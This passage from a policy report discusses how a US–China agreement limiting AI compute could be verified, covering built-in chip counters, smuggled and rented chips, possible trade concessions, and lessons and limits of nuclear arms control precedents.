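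| Operation counter inside the chip | How much computation the chip has done | 18 months to four years of development, then about four years to spread |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews 20 such methods and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. It argues that they don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as they reveal tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, works to a similar standard.

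### The chips inspectors would miss

Chips are easiest to track while a few companies make the world's advanced ones. Governments could require TSMC and Nvidia to record every chip or build a counter into it, which would cover most new AI chips. Scher and Thiergart say that export controls help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments must cooperate.

The same controls have led to smuggling, which makes China's chips harder to count. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled compute differ by about 1.3 million H100 equivalents, enough for 26 clusters of 50,000 H100s, so a treaty could not start from a reliable count unless Beijing helped to find the chips. A Chinese company that declared its smuggled chips would give American prosecutors evidence against its suppliers, so the two governments would probably have to agree on an amnesty first.

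Chips that Chinese developers rent abroad are easier to monitor than chips in China, because they sit in countries such as Malaysia, in data centres that depend on American suppliers. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that IFP had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from overseas rental by the end of 2027. The November rule is already pushing Chinese developers towards domestic chips. If they switch, more of their compute will be in China, where outsiders can inspect it only if Beijing allows it.

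Chinese chip production permanently removes the advantage, because Washington cannot order Huawei to put a counter in its chips or send inspectors to SMIC without Beijing's consent. If development of a built-in counter began in 2027, chips with it would be widespread between about 2032 and 2035, around the time China could be making advanced chips in large numbers.

China might accept hardware-based limits if it helped design the hardware. Beijing already distrusts American hardware, as its complaints about Nvidia's H20 chip showed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes one proposal that uses an open-source security processor, so engineers from both countries could examine its plans. Chinese engineers would still have to verify that the finished chips matched the plans.

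### What Washington could trade

Washington can offer to ease its technology restrictions in return for limits on AI. It could, for example, allow sales of better chips to Chinese data centres that admit inspectors. It made a similar trade in 2025, when it suspended a blacklist rule as part of the deal that paused China's mineral controls.

Finished American chips with built-in checks would help Washington keep verifying an agreement through its own suppliers, but Beijing may not want them because it is trying to rely less on American chips. It has kept most approved H200s out of the mainland to protect domestic makers, and in the 2025 trade talks it asked for high-bandwidth memory instead. Memory would help China make more of its own chips, so Washington would lose that means of verification sooner.

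Either trade would also depend on Washington keeping its word, and it reversed its H20 policy twice in 2025. The trade boards that the two leaders set up in 2026 don't cover advanced chips, AI or export controls, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Officials would therefore have to negotiate either trade elsewhere, most likely in the talks between Bessent and He.

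### The nuclear precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons despite deep distrust, and while Washington and its allies were restricting technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Their first agreement on missiles, in 1972, relied mainly on satellites to count launchers. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and each could keep inspectors at the gates of a missile factory in the other's country.

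When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles, each could already destroy the other, so an equal limit left neither at the other's mercy. American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones, so an equal cap on compute would restrict the American companies more, while a cap in proportion to what each side has now would keep China in second place. Missiles have no civilian use, while the chips that train a dangerous model also run hospitals' software and online shops. Inspectors in a data centre would be close to the trade secrets of companies that compete with firms from the inspectors' own country.

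The closest nuclear parallel to counting chips is counting enriched uranium, which comes from a small number of complicated plants. But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same, while the compute needed for a given level of AI ability falls every year, so negotiators would have to keep lowering any compute limit. Countries can also reduce the number of missiles by destroying them, but Kimi K3's weights fit on a single hard disk, and anyone may already have a copy. An agreement on chips can affect which models developers train next, but it cannot recall the ones they have released.
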